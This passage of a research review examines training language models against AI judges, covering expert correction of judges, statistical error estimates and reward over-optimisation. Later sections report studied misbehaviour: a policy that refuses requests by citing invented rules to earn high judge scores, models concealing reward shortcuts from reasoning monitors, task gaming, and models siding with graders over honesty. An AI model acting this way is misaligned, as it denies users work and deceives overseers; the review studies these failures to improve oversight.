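| What clinicians compared | Trained agent better | Tied | Untrained agent better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness of information gathering | 90.7% | – | – |
| Appropriateness of the management plan | 75.3% | – | – |
| Diagnostic assessment | 66.0% | – | – |
| Natural conversation | 47.4% | 49.5% | 3.1% |
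| Safety of the management plan | 42.3% | 54.6% | 3.1% |
| Empathy and tone | 29.9% | 62% | 8.2% |

The two agents did not differ significantly in how often they made things up. The trained agent's main advantage was asking more of the right questions. A clinician can easily see that from a transcript, but it is harder to tell whether the patient would have been better off.

Gains were more modest on diagnostic tests with known answers. Accuracy rose from 81.4% to 85.6% on one set of simulated cases, and from 53.5% to 60.0% on another based on real hospital records. Neither change was statistically significant. On a third test, where the agent had to question the patient and then name the illness in its own words, accuracy rose from 58.1% to 62.8%. The paper describes this change as non-significant too, but the two confidence intervals barely overlap, which suggests a real improvement. The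 reward probably improved how the agent worked more than its ability to reach the right diagnosis, which was already good.

### Why the evidence for scientific reasoning is weaker

The AI judges in the last row of the first table did not supply the reward, so the policy cannot merely have learned o3-mini's quirks. But the judges applied the same six criteria, so any fault in the criteria would affect their judgements too. Kumbhar and colleagues also report that their method did better under an independent rubric.

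Four graduate students, two in chemistry and two in computer science, ranked the methods without knowing their source. They are closer to experts than the freelancers in the study by Wen and colleagues, but they couldn't test whether the methods would work. The 71.4% also pools comparisons of the traces version with the untrained model and with a version trained by GRPO without traces. It therefore doesn't show how often people preferred the traces version to the other trained one, which is the comparison that matters for the paper's main claim.

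On that comparison, the AI judges' scores showed an average gain of 4.1 points out of 100, or about 0.2 on the original five-point scale. The prompts may account for some of this gain. Only the prompt for the version with traces included instructions to put "pass/fail" checks in each step and refer explicitly to the constraints. The judge's instructions give credit for explicit acceptance criteria, and testability was one of the two criteria on which scores improved most. In one example, the trained model offered a "90%+ accuracy reduction in robustness loss", which looks like a precise target but has no clear meaning.

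The traces seem to help the model. When the trained Llama model wrote its steps without them, its score on AI problems fell from 52.6 to 49.5, although it had learned to write traces first, so leaving them out also put it in an unfamiliar situation. In another test, the model assigned a finished step a higher probability when given the matching trace than when given no trace or one from a different problem. This shows a connection between the two texts, but a step that only repeated words from its trace would pass the same test.

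Neither the AI judges nor the students rated the reasoning traces in the final evaluation, so the study provides expert evidence only about the research methods. This is a large gap for anyone who wants to train a model to give explanations, since the traces are the part that most resembles an explanation.

### Training compared with better instructions

An AI judge can be a cheap source of reward. The main TherapyGym run took under four and a half hours and cost about $700 at public prices, including $576 for the judge. The judge scored 17,920 conversations at about three cents each. If we assume ten minutes per conversation, a practitioner would have needed nearly 3,000 hours to read and rate them all.

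A developer might get much of the benefit without training. The therapist model's original prompt was two sentences saying that it was a professional CBT therapist and should be colloquial and concise. Huang and colleagues also used the judge's feedback to rewrite this prompt automatically, without changing the model. This raised the average score for the nine rewarded skills from 0.23 to 0.49, compared with 0.59 after reinforcement learning. As measured by the judge, the new prompt produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from reinforcement learning. The untrained model evidently had a good deal of knowledge of CBT that the original prompt did not bring out.

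In the same study, Direct Preference Optimization reached only 0.34 with a similar number of judged conversations. Imitating transcripts of human therapists lowered the score to 0.15. The transcripts may have been poor examples for such short conversations, or the judge may undervalue how human therapists talk. Ratings from clinicians could help settle this.

Liévin and colleagues tested a different alternative by putting five of the best consultations from the training run in the untrained model's prompt. This raised its management score from 0.825 to 0.843, while the trained agent scored 0.927. The clinicians' comparison is a better test of whether instructions, rather than examples, can replace training, because both agents used prompts and tools that experts had already tuned for the untrained model. Clinicians still strongly preferred the trained agent, so in medicine the reward added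 something that careful prompting had not. Nobody has made the equivalent comparison for the therapy model, which the clinicians rated only against the version with the two-sentence prompt.

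## A small number of expert judgements used to correct an AI judge

Clinicians rated the therapy and consultation models after training, too late to change the reward. A developer could instead use some of that expert time during training to correct the judge. Experts can also score a small random sample of outputs to estimate how far off the judge's scores are on average. This takes fewer expert judgements, but it helps measure a policy, not train it.

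### Updating the judge during training

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studies tasks where experts can tell good work from bad but have time to judge only a small fraction of the outputs. An AI judge scores every output during training. At intervals, an expert writes critiques of some of the policy's latest outputs and scores each from 0 to 100. The researchers use this feedback to update the judge, then continue training.

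They tried the method on two tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, wrote 1,000-word short stories. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, read proposals for research on making AI systems behave as intended and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. In both tasks, the judge started as a copy of the model being trained.

One way to update the judge is to change its prompt. A strong model reads ten outputs, along with the expert's critiques and the judge's own, and writes a rubric to bring the judge's rankings closer to the expert's. For the stories, Ye and Benton generated 20 rubrics this way, kept the three that best matched the expert, and averaged their scores. They then trained the policy in rounds of 50 steps. After each round, the expert scored 100 new outputs, and if the scores had fallen significantly, training stopped until the judge had a new rubric.

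The other way to correct the judge is to fine-tune it to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores. Judges trained this way were harder for the policy to exploit, so Ye and Benton updated them at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps instead of waiting for expert scores to fall.

### A stronger model in the expert's place

In place of human experts, Claude Opus 4.1 critiqued the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 critiqued the plans, each with a prompt telling it that it was an expert in the field. Each model was much stronger than the judge it corrected.

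This substitution allowed a comparison that nobody could afford with people. Ye and Benton also trained each policy directly on the expert's scores for every output, which took on the order of 100,000 scores. They treated the result as the best achievable and measured every other method by its performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (expert score with the method − expert score before training) / (expert score after direct training − expert score before training)

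Direct training raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. A method that raised the story score by 13.7 points would therefore recover 35% of the gap.

The experiment shows that a weak judge can learn a stronger grader's standard from a fraction of the outputs. It is less informative about how many judgements a human expert would need to provide. Opus was fairly consistent, as its repeated scores for the same story had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points, while the physicians in HealthBench disagreed on more than a fifth of cases. Opus also wrote a detailed critique every time, whereas people get tired and can't always put their reasons into words. Another model's critiques may also be easier for a language model to imitate than a person's, especially when both models come from the same developer, as Haiku and Opus do.

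Opus also supplied the final scores, so recovering 100% of the gap means that Opus scored the stories as highly as those from a policy trained directly on its scores. If direct training taught that policy to exploit quirks in Opus's scoring, a method that recovers the whole gap may have taught its policy to do the same. Nobody asked human readers about the stories or ran the planned experiments.

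*NewsBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI news reporting, used a similar procedure with real experts. An AI coding agent revised each judge's instructions wherever that judge disagreed with the experts' labels, and repeated this until agreement stopped improving. So the correction step is practical with people, but the benchmark used its judges for evaluation, not as a training reward.

### How much the corrections recovered

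| Reward during training | Stories: gap recovered | Stories: expert samples | Plans: gap recovered | Plans: expert samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected judge | 8% | – | 39% | – |
| Judge with updated prompts | up to 35% | 50 times fewer | up to 35% | 30 times fewer |
| Judge fine-tuned on critiques, smaller budget | about 80% | up to 20 times fewer | 100% | 10 times fewer |
| Judge fine-tuned on critiques, larger budget | 100% | 3 times fewer | 100% | – |

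An expert sample is one output that the expert graded, and the savings are relative to direct training. The top row somewhat overstates how well the uncorrected judges perform, because Ye and Benton used expert scores to find the point where each run should have stopped. Without those scores, the policy would have gone on training past its best point.

Updating the judge's prompt helped with the stories but not with the research plans, where the uncorrected judge did at least as well. The researchers ran each method only once or twice, so the difference between 35% and 39% means little. Haiku seems to have been a decent judge of research plans already. In both tasks, nearly all the benefit came from the first round of rubrics. Putting full graded examples in the judge's prompt mostly worked worse than using rubrics. Picking outputs on which the judge was unsure, or disagreed most with the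 expert, was no better than picking at random.

Ye and Benton also tried using the expert's critiques to rewrite the policy's instructions without changing its weights. This recovered nothing for the stories and 25% for the plans. A rewritten prompt recovered much more in the therapy study, where the original prompt was very short and probably left more room for improvement.

The prompt updates for stories still used about 3,000 critiques, which implies that direct training used about 150,000. The table below converts the savings into human time, assuming a person needs ten minutes to read a story and write a critique.

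| Method for stories | Expert samples | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| Direct training | 150,000 | 25,000 hours |
| Fine-tuned judge, larger budget | 50,000 | 8,300 hours |
| Fine-tuned judge, smaller budget | 7,500 | 1,250 hours |
| Updated prompts | 3,000 | 500 hours |

A university group could perhaps get 500 hours of a specialist's time, but in this experiment that produced only about a third of the possible improvement. Fine-tuning a judge also requires most of the expert samples early. Training Qwen on a small first batch made its rankings agree less with the expert's, and only training repeatedly on a larger batch reversed this.

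### Why scores without reasons did worse

For the stories, Ye and Benton also trained a judge to predict only the expert's score, not the critique. It had as many expert samples as the larger-budget judge in the table, but the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps of each update. Each update sharply improved the judge's agreement with the expert on the policy's current stories, but the improvement soon disappeared as the stories changed.

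A likely reason is that many different rules can predict the same scores. Suppose the expert gives high scores to a batch of stories that happen to contain a lot of sensory detail. A judge trained on scores may learn to reward sensory detail, and the policy will then add more of it to every story. If the critique explains that the detail worked because it revealed something about a character, a judge trained to write such critiques has to identify that connection. It is then more likely to give a low score to a story with pointless detail, even if the first batch contained no such stories.

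Another result supports this explanation. The researchers gave the judge the expert's critique without the score, had it write its own grading, and then fine-tuned it to produce that grading without the critique. This recovered about 80% of the gap, as did training on critiques and scores together. The critiques therefore contained nearly all the useful information. This is convenient because many people find it easier to explain what is wrong with a text than to choose between 71 and 74 out of 100.

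However, the judge trained on scores alone also produced a number directly, while the others wrote out their reasons first. Some of the difference may come from reasoning before scoring rather than from the content of the expert's reasons.

Collecting new critiques as training progressed also mattered. Ye and Benton used the fine-tuned judge from each round to train a new policy from scratch. All the judges agreed with the expert about equally well on the untrained model's stories. But the first-round judge, which had learnt only from those early stories, could not recover the whole gap. The judges from the second and third rounds had learnt from faults that appear only after some training, and they could recover it.

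This also means a developer can't fully test a judge before training starts. Ye and Benton measured agreement by comparing the judge's advantages with the expert's for outputs to the same prompt. Judges with higher agreement usually trained better policies. Yet agreement was sometimes positive while the expert's scores were falling, and measuring it cleanly took around 1,000 expert samples.

### Estimating a judge's average error

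It takes much less expert time to find out how good a policy's outputs are on average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general method for combining a few trustworthy measurements with many predictions from a model, without assuming anything about the model's accuracy. Applied to an AI judge, the estimator is

estimate = judge's average over many outputs + average of (expert's score − judge's score) over a small sample

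The second term estimates the judge's average error and removes it. For example, suppose a judge marks 5,000 outputs as pass (1) or fail (0), and its average is 0.70. An expert and the judge both mark another 100 outputs, chosen at random. The expert's marks are lower by 0.08 on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.4. (This is roughly what happens if the judge passes 12 outputs that the expert fails, and fails four that the expert passes.) The estimate is then

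0.70 − 0.08 = 0.62

To see how precise this is, one adds the uncertainty from the two samples. The variance of a pass rate p over N outputs is p(1 − p)/N, so

variance = 0.70 × 0.30 / 5,000 + 0.4² / 100 = 0.00004 + 0.00160 = 0.00164

With n expert labels and no judge, the variance would be 0.62 × 0.38 / n, which equals 0.00164 when n is about 143. An estimate from 100 expert labels and the judge is therefore as precise as one from about 143 expert labels alone. The 95% confidence interval is still wide, running from about 0.54 to 0.70.

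Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 expert labels. Even with unlimited judged outputs, the corrected estimate would be only as precise as one from 147 expert labels. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) uses illustrative prices of $5 for a human judgement and at most $0.01 for an AI one. At those prices, the corrected estimate costs about $551, a modest saving on the $715 for the 143 human labels that would match its precision. Asking the judge about each output several times reduces the random variation in its scores but not its bias.

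*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) improves precision a little by mixing the corrected estimate with the plain average of the expert's marks. In the example, the best mixture gives the corrected estimate a weight of about two-thirds, and the 100 labels are then worth about 168. With the right weight, the mixture is never less precise than the expert's marks alone.

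A poorly chosen correction can give a less precise estimate than the human labels alone. An older method estimates how often the judge correctly labels good outputs and how often it correctly labels bad ones, then uses these two rates to adjust the judge's pass rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction of this kind and shows that it improves on human labels alone only under some conditions. In the example above, using it with the 100 labels would be only about as precise as using 70 labels alone, according to the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026). That paper also proves that the estimator from *Prediction-Powered Inference* is always more precise than the older method in large samples.

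The correction is reliable only if the experts label a random sample. It also can't reuse labels from tuning the judge, because they would make the judge's error look too small. Each policy needs new labels, since the judge may score one policy too high and another too low.

Skipping the correction is risky even when the judge seems good. In simulations from *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), statistical tests on uncorrected scores produced too many false findings. For many measures of agreement, the risk of false findings was highest when the judge and people agreed almost perfectly, presumably because there is so little random noise that even a small consistent bias looks like a significant result. Arawjo sets a minimum of 15 human labels for any correction.

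### What the estimate is good for in training

The estimator corrects only the judge's average, and subtracting 0.08 from every reward would have no effect in GRPO.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) computes its reward by averaging the judge's answers over different orders of the options, then using a small labelled set to fit two parameters that turn the judge's confidence into a realistic probability. Averaging over orders can change which output scores higher, as it did for Lee and colleagues. A two-parameter fit like this normally only stretches or shifts the scale, so it can't correct a judge that ranks two explanations wrongly.

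The estimator is more useful for deciding when to stop. Ye and Benton spent most of the expert samples in their prompt-update runs on checking whether the policy was still improving and on choosing between judges. Each rubric needed only ten graded outputs. If the stories had been marked pass or fail with the error rates in the example, a check using about 60 expert labels and the best weighting would have been as precise as their checks with 100.

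Small declines would still be hard to detect. If two versions of the policy were compared using the basic estimator and a separate sample of 100 labels for each, the pass rate would have to fall by about 11 percentage points for the drop to be statistically significant. Using the same prompts for both versions should help, because some prompts are harder than others. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends choosing the number of human labels in advance, based on how well human and judge ratings predict each other. In the example, an estimate accurate to within five percentage points would need about 260 expert labels with the judge's help and 360 without it.

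### Why the saving is at most half

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how much any such correction can achieve. Let b be the share of the policy's outputs that are really good, and a the share on which the judge's mark is right. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones. They first show that no unbiased estimator based on random samples of this kind can make the expert labels worth more than

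1 / (1 − ρ²)

times their number. They then prove that if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the policy (0.5 ≤ a ≤ b), ρ² is at most 0.5. The multiple is therefore at most 2, so the judge can't reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half, however many outputs it marks.

An AI judge whose accuracy is no higher than the share of good outputs makes at least as many mistakes as there are bad outputs. Suppose 900 of 1,000 outputs are good and the judge classifies 90% of the 1,000 correctly. It makes 100 mistakes, and the value of its verdicts as evidence depends on how those mistakes are split between good and bad outputs.

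| The judge's 100 mistakes | Outputs it fails | ρ² | Most that 100 expert labels can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails 100 good outputs | 200, of which 100 are bad | 0.44 | 180 |
| Fails 50 good outputs, passes 50 bad ones | 100, of which 50 are bad | 0.20 | 125 |
| Passes all 100 bad outputs | None | No correlation | 100 |

All three judges agree with the truth 90% of the time, but the last contributes nothing because it passes everything. The agreement rate alone is therefore a weak guide to how much expert time a judge will save. Arawjo suggests using a judge only if ρ² is at least about 0.4, and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use.

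The saving in expert labels also shrinks as training succeeds. If 600 of the 1,000 outputs were good, and the judge's mistakes were split evenly between good outputs marked bad and bad outputs marked good, 100 expert labels could be worth up to 268 used without the judge. With 900 good outputs, they could be worth only up to 125, even if the judge were just as accurate.

Without correction, a judge weaker than the models it compares can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 70 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets those 70 and another 10 right, and model B gets those 70 and another 20 right. Whenever a model gets a question wrong, it gives the same wrong answer as the judge. Marked against the judge's answers, A scores 90 and B scores 80. Used as a reward, this judge would penalise the policy for learning to answer correctly the questions the judge gets wrong.

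In Dorner and colleagues' experiments with multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, the saving stayed below a factor of two except when a leading model judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a verdict helped, but the saving exceeded a factor of two only for models less accurate than the judge. These judges date from 2024, but the theorem depends on the judge's accuracy relative to the policy's, so it applies equally to a current judge and policy. The theorem also applies to lay raters used in place of experts.

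Making judging easier than the task raises the limit on how many expert judgements an AI judge can save. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the policy, the maximum saving rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. In the medical consultation study, judging was easier because the judge had the patient's case file, which the policy didn't. A good rubric can have a similar effect, and later test results would help a judge assess a blood-test explanation.

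This limit is compatible with the 10- or 20-fold savings that Ye and Benton report. An unbiased estimate has to remove the judge's error completely, whereas a policy can improve as long as the judge usually ranks its outputs in the right order. Fine-tuning also makes the judge more accurate, while the theorem assumes a fixed judge. But a developer who wants to measure how good the final policy is can still save on expert labels only up to the theorem's limit.

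### What a developer can check without expert labels

Some AI judges are bad enough to reject before an expert spends any time on them. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) designed a series of checks to identify such judges and tried them on an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They fine-tuned two small models, Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, each on three different amounts of data. Five AI judges then scored 1,200 of the models' responses on seven qualities, such as correctness and safety. Claude Sonnet 5 had written all the training scenarios and reference answers, and no dental expert had reviewed them.

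The simplest checks are for unusable scores. Gemma-4-31B-it returned no score in 137 of 8,400 cases, mostly for correctness and completeness, and rerunning those cases didn't help. Qwen3.8-27B returned values outside the five permitted scores 8% of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol gave every response full marks for following instructions in four of the six sets, and a policy could learn nothing from identical scores used as a reward.

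Testing judges on obviously broken outputs is more revealing. Thirty-five of the Qwen model's responses ran on until they hit the length limit, and nearly all of these contained repeated, unrelated or invented text after the feedback. Four judges scored these responses 0.37 to 0.55 lower for relevance, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the same model's other responses. Granite-4.2-30B gave them 0.98 for relevance, against 0.99 for the others, and gave both groups the same score for correctness. Without a specialist, a developer can create broken outputs and reject any judge that fails to mark them down.

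DeShong and colleagues also tested whether any judge favoured models from its own family. They found no clear case, although the test could have missed a small preference. They then checked whether the choice between the two coaching models depended on the judge. The Granite model had the better score in 29 of 35 combinations of judge and quality, but few of the differences were statistically significant, and some came from the Qwen model's broken responses. For correctness, the five judges' average scores for the same Granite model ranged from 0.73 to 0.95, but each judge's average scores for the two models differed by at most 0.04.

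Comparing judges with each other is the weakest of these checks. The researchers kept a local judge if its rankings matched those of two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, about as well as those two matched each other. But the commercial models' safety scores had a correlation of only 0.34, so a local judge could meet this standard and still judge safety poorly, as could both commercial models.

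Strong agreement among AI judges would not show that they are right either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges made such similar mistakes that together they gave only about as much information as two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. DeShong and colleagues therefore use their checks to choose a judge for expert review. They have not yet done the last stage, in which experts grade the responses independently.

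The checks can still help experts decide which responses to read. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged invented claims in 39 responses that none of the other judges flagged. A dental hygienist could read those responses to find out whether it flagged too much or caught errors that the others missed. The hygienist's labels could not go into the estimator, however, because the 39 responses are not a random sample. Measuring the judge's average error would require a separate set chosen at random.

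## What happens when a model is trained hard against an AI judge

A judge that passes every check before training can still fail during it, because reinforcement learning makes whatever the judge overrates more common. A fault that was rare in the starting model's outputs can end up in nearly all of them. The outputs usually improve before over-optimisation sets in. Detecting this takes a lot of work because somebody has to keep measuring the outputs' real quality.

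Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense of human judgement by using a model in place of people. They defined quality as the score given by a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and the researchers used most of those labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. When they then trained policies against the smaller models, those models' scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose at first and then fell.

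### The shape of the rise and fall

A simple formula fitted the gold scores well:

gold score = d × (α − β × log d), where d = √KL(policy, starting model)

Here d measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model, and the gold score starts at zero. The constant α sets how quickly the score rises, and β sets how soon the rise ends. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked later and higher.

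Under the same formula, a policy that stops too early or too late, at x times the distance of the peak, achieves a fraction x × (1 − log x) of the best possible gain, whatever the values of α and β.

| Distance, relative to the peak | Share of the best gain |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 89% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 2.72 | 0% |

In these experiments the distance grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. A developer who stopped halfway to the peak would therefore lose about 15% of the gain, while one who trained for twice as long as it took to reach the peak would lose 39%. When it is unclear where the peak is, it is better to stop too early than too late.

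Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked much like early stopping. At a given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose its score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. The expected gain in quality is then

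gain in score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of every point gained is real improvement, so the score exaggerates the gain but quality never falls. The researchers attribute the fall in quality mainly to the policy producing outputs unlike those the reward model learnt from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model will keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

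Gao and colleagues found that more data helped, but they found no clean formula that a developer paying experts could use to predict how much extra labels would postpone the peak. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also points out this gap. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learnt almost nothing, but those models were based on GPT-3, and a current AI judge has far more knowledge before it is trained on any labels.

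Over-optimisation also happens without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of curve for methods that train the policy directly on comparisons. Correcting for length did not prevent it and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and warned that their formulas might no longer hold once models could. More recent work suggests that even a small model can now do so.

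### Judges trained to imitate a stronger judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design with newer models. (This is not the Liu, Shi and Sun group that wrote the survey for statisticians.) The reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that reasons before it answers. It scored outputs from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models learnt to imitate it from about 164,000 examples.

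The smaller non-reasoning judges learnt to give only a score. The smaller reasoning judges also learnt to reproduce the reference judge's written reasoning, and were then trained with GRPO, which gave more reward the closer their scores were to the reference judge's.

The researchers used these judges to train three small policies on general requests for up to 1,200 steps. They then compared scores from the judge used in training with the reference judge's scores. The table also shows how well each judge agreed with the reference judge on 738 test examples, where 100 is perfect agreement.

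| Judge used in training | Agreement on the test set | Reference scores during training |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14 billion parameters | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| The same, with rubrics | 89.7 | Similar pattern |
| Reasoning, 4 billion | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| Reasoning, 8 billion | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, without imitating the reference judge's reasoning | 85.1 | Similar to non-reasoning judges |
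| Reasoning, 8 billion, without imitating the reference judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Similar to non-reasoning judges |

The judge with the highest agreement on the test set failed in training, while a judge with nearly the lowest agreement did not. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed by less than one point in agreement but had opposite results in training. Agreement on a fixed test set was therefore almost useless for choosing between these judges, probably because the test outputs came from other models, none of which had learnt to exploit the judge.

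Most policies trained with the non-reasoning judges eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their training judge. Larger judges raised the peak in the reference scores and delayed the fall, as in the earlier experiment, but neither the largest judge nor a KL penalty prevented the fall.

Rubrics made the judges more accurate but did not solve the problem. For each request, gpt-oss-120b wrote a rubric for the non-reasoning judge, based on the request and some general rules but without an expert's answer. The rubrics raised the agreement of an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge from 41.7 to 60.9, but the policy trained against the fine-tuned version still learnt to exploit it. Rubrics that contain specialist facts might be harder to exploit, but the experiment did not test them.

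### What earned the high scores

With the reasoning judges, the reference scores increased slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply, but the outputs showed that the training had not succeeded. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from the policy based on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. The policy consistently refused the user's request by citing an invented rule, then added text vouching for its own refusal.

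The reference judge gave these outputs high scores. Its prompt already contained rules against manipulation, because similar tricks had appeared in preliminary tests. The researchers then added rules against this specific strategy, but the judge still missed it.

The strategy also misled a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard-V2, a popular benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. This score was slightly higher than that of DeepSeek-R1, a far more capable model. On the benchmark's difficult general requests, the policy scored only 39.1%. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of outputs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the difficult requests. The policies based on the two other models did not reach the same level on the benchmark, so not every run produces a strategy this effective.

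Liu and colleagues conclude correctly that reasoning judges are more effective by the reference judge's standard, but that standard itself failed. The reasoning judges had apparently copied gpt-oss-120b so well that they shared its weakness, and training taught the policy to exploit it. A person who had asked for a story and received a refusal would have noticed the failure at once. An experiment with an AI judge as the reference therefore can't establish whether reasoning judges bring a policy closer to what people want.

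These results are consistent with the therapy study, in which clinicians confirmed most of the improvement measured by an AI judge. In a full run by Liu and colleagues, the judge scored at least 1.2 million outputs, nearly 70 times as many as in the therapy study. The clinicians' ratings show that moderate training against a judge can help, but they don't show what would happen in a much longer run.

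### The price of a reasoning judge

A reasoning judge can need as much computing power as the policy, because it writes out its reasoning for every output. Liu and colleagues trained each policy on four machines, each with eight A100 chips, and used four more machines to run the judge. A full run took about 120 hours:

4 machines × 8 chips × 120 hours = 3,840 chip-hours for the judge

At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, this is about $7,700, or at most 0.6 cents per output. Training the judge took roughly another 800 to 1,500 chip-hours. This is still far cheaper than having people score the outputs, but a non-reasoning judge would cost much less.

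Shorter reasoning saves money but weakens the judge. Cutting the average length from 982 tokens to 43 lowered agreement with the reference judge from 89.3 to 79.9, and the reference scores again fell as training continued. Comparing pairs is even more expensive because eight outputs make 28 pairs. Training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as training with one that scored outputs individually.

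### Putting pressure on the written reasoning

A developer who wants good explanations might have the judge score the policy's reasoning as well as its answer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Google tracked shortcuts, meaning ways of earning the reward without doing the task as intended. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

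Over the same run, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

A monitor that counted only the words would have recorded a large improvement.

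This run was small and was not part of any released model. But Google also did a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout that run. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change. The effect probably varies in size between models, because some can control their written reasoning better than others. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that an older Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has more of this control than any current model.

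Rewarding explanations for how they read applies the same kind of pressure. Suppose a model relies heavily on a patient's age when it reads blood tests, and the judge marks down explanations that mention age. The model can get a higher reward by relying less on age or by just not mentioning it. The explanation reads the same either way, so the judge gives it the same reward, and so would a human specialist.

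As a precaution, developers can leave the reasoning unscored and reward a separate explanation for being clear and correct. The explanation may leave things out, but developers can compare it with the unscored reasoning. If the reasoning repeatedly mentions the patient's age and the explanation never does, the explanation is probably unfaithful. The unscored reasoning may also be incomplete, so this check can reveal some omissions but can't rule out others.

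### Loopholes in checkable rewards

A verifiable reward does not depend on a judge's taste, but a policy can still exploit whatever the checking program misses. The faulty programs in the experiment by Wen and colleagues are one example, and the early policies in the gamble study that always predicted 50% are a milder one.

Current models do this too, and not always out of simple habit. The post *why do models task game* examined cases in which models met a task's scoring criteria without doing what the user wanted. Whether DeepSeek v4 Pro did this depended on its beliefs about oversight, how capable the grader was, and whether partial success would earn points. However, Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

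Loopholes in a program are usually easier to close than those in a judge. If a policy passes weak tests with faulty code, the developer can add a test that the faulty code always fails. Liu and colleagues tried to close loopholes in their judge by adding rules to its prompt, but the rules didn't work. However, a program's advantage applies only to the part of an output that it can check, which for most explanations is the answer and not the reasons.

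### Models that learn to side with the grader

A policy can exploit a grader without representing it internally, because training reinforces whatever scores well. A model that has learnt to work out what its grader rewards and acts on that knowledge poses a different problem. It may be hard to detect, because it behaves exactly like a well-intentioned model as long as the grader rewards the right things.

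*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a way to tell the two apart. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learnt that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learnt the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to either break a promise to a supervisor or leave the task unfinished. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

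| Version of o3 | Grader believed to reward finishing | Grader believed to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended largely on what it believed the grader would reward. The same tendency appeared in trivial coding style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users or developers. Behaviour changed comparatively little during training when the conflict did not involve the grader.

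The strength of the trend varied between evaluations, and the early and late versions came from a single training run. The results also don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. But a second experiment gave a similar result. The researchers tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. So besides letting a few bad programs through, weak tests may make a model that learns to exploit them more responsive to graders in general.

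An AI judge's known biases would be easier to exploit if the model could anticipate them. A model that expects its judge to like detailed answers can write them from the start, without discovering the preference by trial and error. Højmark and colleagues argue that training on more varied tasks may not help, since a model that correctly guesses the grader's preferences gets as much reward as one that does what its developers intend.

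### Remedies and the evidence for them

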